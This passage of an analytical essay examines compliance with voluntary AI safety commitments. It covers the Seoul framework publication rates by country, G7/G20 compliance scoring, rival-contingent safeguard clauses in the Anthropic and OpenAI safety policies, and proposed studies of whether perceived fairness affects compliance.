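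A separate list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the companies that had not published. Sorted by home country, the signers look like this:

| Home country | Signers | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Canada, France, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 6 | 3 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

The two American companies without a framework were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Inflection AI. In the middle group, Cohere, Naver and G42 had published frameworks, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had not, and Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its own devices. The three Chinese signers were Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

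Nine of the eleven American signers complied, compared with three of the nine others. If home country made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in fifteen, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The gap is also hard to interpret. Chinese companies may have felt little loyalty to a text announced by the British and South Korean governments, which would be a matter of procedural fairness. But MiniMax and 01.AI joined after the text was public, so they knew what they were accepting. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024, and some may have considered those more important. Others may have had too few staff to write a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that companies outside China have also failed to publish one.

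Some of the published frameworks lacked elements that the Seoul text requires. By METR's reading, nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the twenty signers had published such thresholds, although all had promised to define the point at which risks became intolerable.

Later counts of published frameworks will be weaker evidence of voluntary compliance. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so it would be hard to tell whether a company that publishes one now is keeping its promise or obeying the law.

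Reporting under the Hiroshima code is optional, so a company that doesn't report hasn't broken a promise, and the number of reports doesn't measure compliance. Twenty organisations submitted reports to the OECD in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, such as NEC and NTT. Japan chaired the G7 when its members wrote the code, so Japanese companies may have felt more committed to it, or their government may have encouraged them to take part.

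### How researchers score governments

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto check whether governments do what they promise at summits. A member gets +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers then convert the average to a percentage:

percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

For example, if seven of eight members score +1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.875, which the formula converts to about 94%. If every member only partly complied, the group would score 50%.

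The researchers score a small selection of promises. Hazra and Bisagni (2024), in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored 20 of the 653 promises from that summit, and none of the 20 was specifically about AI. Later reports have scored two that were:

| Promise | Average | What a member had to do for +1 |
|---|---|---|
| G20, 2023: to share AI's benefits equitably and reduce its risks by cooperating and discussing governance | 100% | Act to promote international cooperation and to further discussion of AI governance |
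| G7, 2024: to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% | Take at least four strong actions, such as setting up retraining programmes |
| G7, 2023: the 20 selected promises, for comparison | 96% | Varied by promise |

The G20 promise sounds like a commitment to distributive fairness. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, defined equitable sharing as spreading AI's benefits broadly and fairly, but their scoring rules did not require members to share anything. They scored members on the means named in the promise, cooperation and discussion, and verbal support could count as cooperation.

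The evidence for Argentina illustrates how difficult it would have been for a government to be judged non-compliant. It included a seminar on AI and web accessibility, a regional conference, and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that countries adopted by consensus in March 2024. Every G20 country belongs to the UN, so each could have claimed the same credit for the resolution.

All twenty members, richer and poorer alike, scored +1. India and the United States got the same score despite having very different amounts of compute to share. The test was too easy to show whether richer and poorer members behaved differently. A stricter test could measure how much compute, money or training each richer member provided and how much of it poorer members received. The poorer members would be the main judges of whether the promise had been kept.

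The G7 promise on work was somewhat harder to keep. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, treated attending meetings and making supportive statements as weak actions, which could earn a score of at most 0. France was the only member to fall short of +1. All the members are rich, so this result can't show whether poorer countries comply less. The G7's 94% compliance was about the same as the 96% average for other subjects a year earlier, so governments seem to have taken AI about as seriously as the rest of their agenda.

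Companies and governments were scored by different standards, so the much lower scores of companies do not mean that governments are more reliable. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only if it could document a particular action, whereas a G20 member could score well by taking part in events that were happening anyway. Neither of the government promises required anyone to test a frontier model or limit its development, and as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, high compliance is unremarkable when parties promise little.

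### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The clearest sign that companies care about what others do is in their own safety frameworks. Several let a company apply weaker safeguards if its rivals do not match them. This is a form of reciprocity, and it has become more prominent since 2023:

| Policy | When the company may do less |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
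| Anthropic, October 2024 | If a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | By default for its most demanding measures, unless rivals are also well protected or it has a clear lead |

OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), although Anthropic had adopted a similar one six months earlier. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can use the clause only if it rigorously confirms what its rival has done, judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,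 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability, so the clause may change.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if rivals did less, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and requires Anthropic to strengthen them if rivals do more. The change affects protections that Anthropic would need for more capable future models. It did not remove any safeguard already in use, and Anthropic added regular public reports on risk.

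Suppose full safeguards rate 10 and the least careful rival's rate 4. Under OpenAI's clause, a company at 10 could lower its safeguards to 5 if the overall risk hardly rose. Under Anthropic's present policy, a company that had planned for 6 would move up to 10 only if all its relevant rivals also had strong safeguards or it had a clear lead. In both cases, one careless rival is enough to leave a company with weaker safeguards.

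A company that breaks the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework could lead other companies to do less on safety, even if its own safeguards are good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety. Such evidence is harder to get when a developer, in China or elsewhere, publishes no framework.

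### Whether the clauses are about fairness

A company might want these clauses because it resents carrying a burden that its rivals avoid. It might also fear losing customers, or believe that its restraint would achieve nothing if others carried on. Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute, and a rival without such monitoring could train more or charge less.

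Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem in which a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind, leaving the least careful ones to set the pace. The July 2026 version of the policy says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was preparing for careless rivals rather than responding to something they had done.

The details of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also fit strategy better than resentment at doing more than rivals. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, whether or not its rivals are careful. A company that mainly disliked unequal burdens would not volunteer to carry one alone whenever it was ahead. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals requires it to stay more protective than they are, so the burden would remain unequal. Both companies seem willing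 to do more than others as long as they don't lose their position and the extra effort isn't pointless. But they wrote these policies for the public, and a company that felt unfairly treated might prefer to talk about safety instead.

One clause resembles a standard of fair burden-sharing. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so would cost no more than it cost the rival, but it does not promise to delay a model to catch up.

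Conditional promises can encourage companies to improve together, but they can also spread weak safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adopting its public reporting. On balance, they still think it is better to admit a limit than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. The older promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because it would then have to pause.

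### Reasons for refusing or changing course

Few of the governments and companies that signed or refused AI commitments have publicly complained about their share of the burden. The United States and Britain gave other reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement in 2025. In July that year, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law it was based on. This is closer to a complaint about legitimacy, since Meta was arguing that the drafters had exceeded their authority. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and said other parts would harm innovation. Both companies also had an obvious interest in lighter rules.

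Anthropic's revision of its policy may be the closest a major developer has come to leaving a voluntary commitment, but the company did not argue that the Seoul commitments required too much of it compared with other signers.

Companies' choices about which agreements to join may be more informative than their public reasons. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic also appear on the published lists for the Paris Call, which came six weeks later. The other four may have preferred the accord's terms or wanted to please the US government, which had not joined the Paris Call. Microsoft, also a US company, signed the Paris Call but not the White House accord, so a company's home government does not fully determine its choice.

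The accord should at least be easier to check than most AI commitments, because it sets deadlines. Its signers are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In January, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors have enough access to detect safety problems.

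### The data that would show whether fairness matters

None of these studies measured whether the parties thought the terms were fair. They mostly scored what companies and governments disclosed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria each, but the criteria covered what the documents commit companies to do, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework. There is also no good evidence of what the signers would have done without their promises.

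Before the parties sign, researchers could ask negotiators and company staff in confidence how fair they think the terms and the process are, what standard of fairness they are using, what compliance would cost, and what they plan to do regardless of the agreement. They would also need answers from the parties that refuse to sign. Independent auditors who haven't seen the answers could later check what each signer did.

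Too few companies have signed these agreements for a study to reliably detect whether perceived fairness affects compliance, and a real but moderate effect would probably be missed. Suppose that ten companies call an agreement fair, ten call it unfair, and nine of the first ten comply. The difference in compliance would be statistically significant by the usual standard only if no more than three of the other ten complied.

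Researchers could get more data from the same companies by asking about each promise separately. Twenty signers with eight promises each would provide 160 pairs of fairness ratings and results. If Cohere, for example, kept the promises it considered fair and broke those it considered unfair, its size and nationality could not explain the difference, because they would be the same for every promise. Self-serving bias could still explain it, so the researchers would have to compare promises that cost a company about the same to keep.

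The laboratory test proposed earlier, of whether people are more likely to keep rules they helped write, could be adapted for real signers. Summit organisers could choose by lot which companies or governments help write a reporting form, then ask all signers to use it for a year. If those that helped write the form filled it in more completely, having a say would be the likely reason. The test would involve little risk because all signers would have the same duties, but it would only show whether fairness affects compliance with an easy promise.
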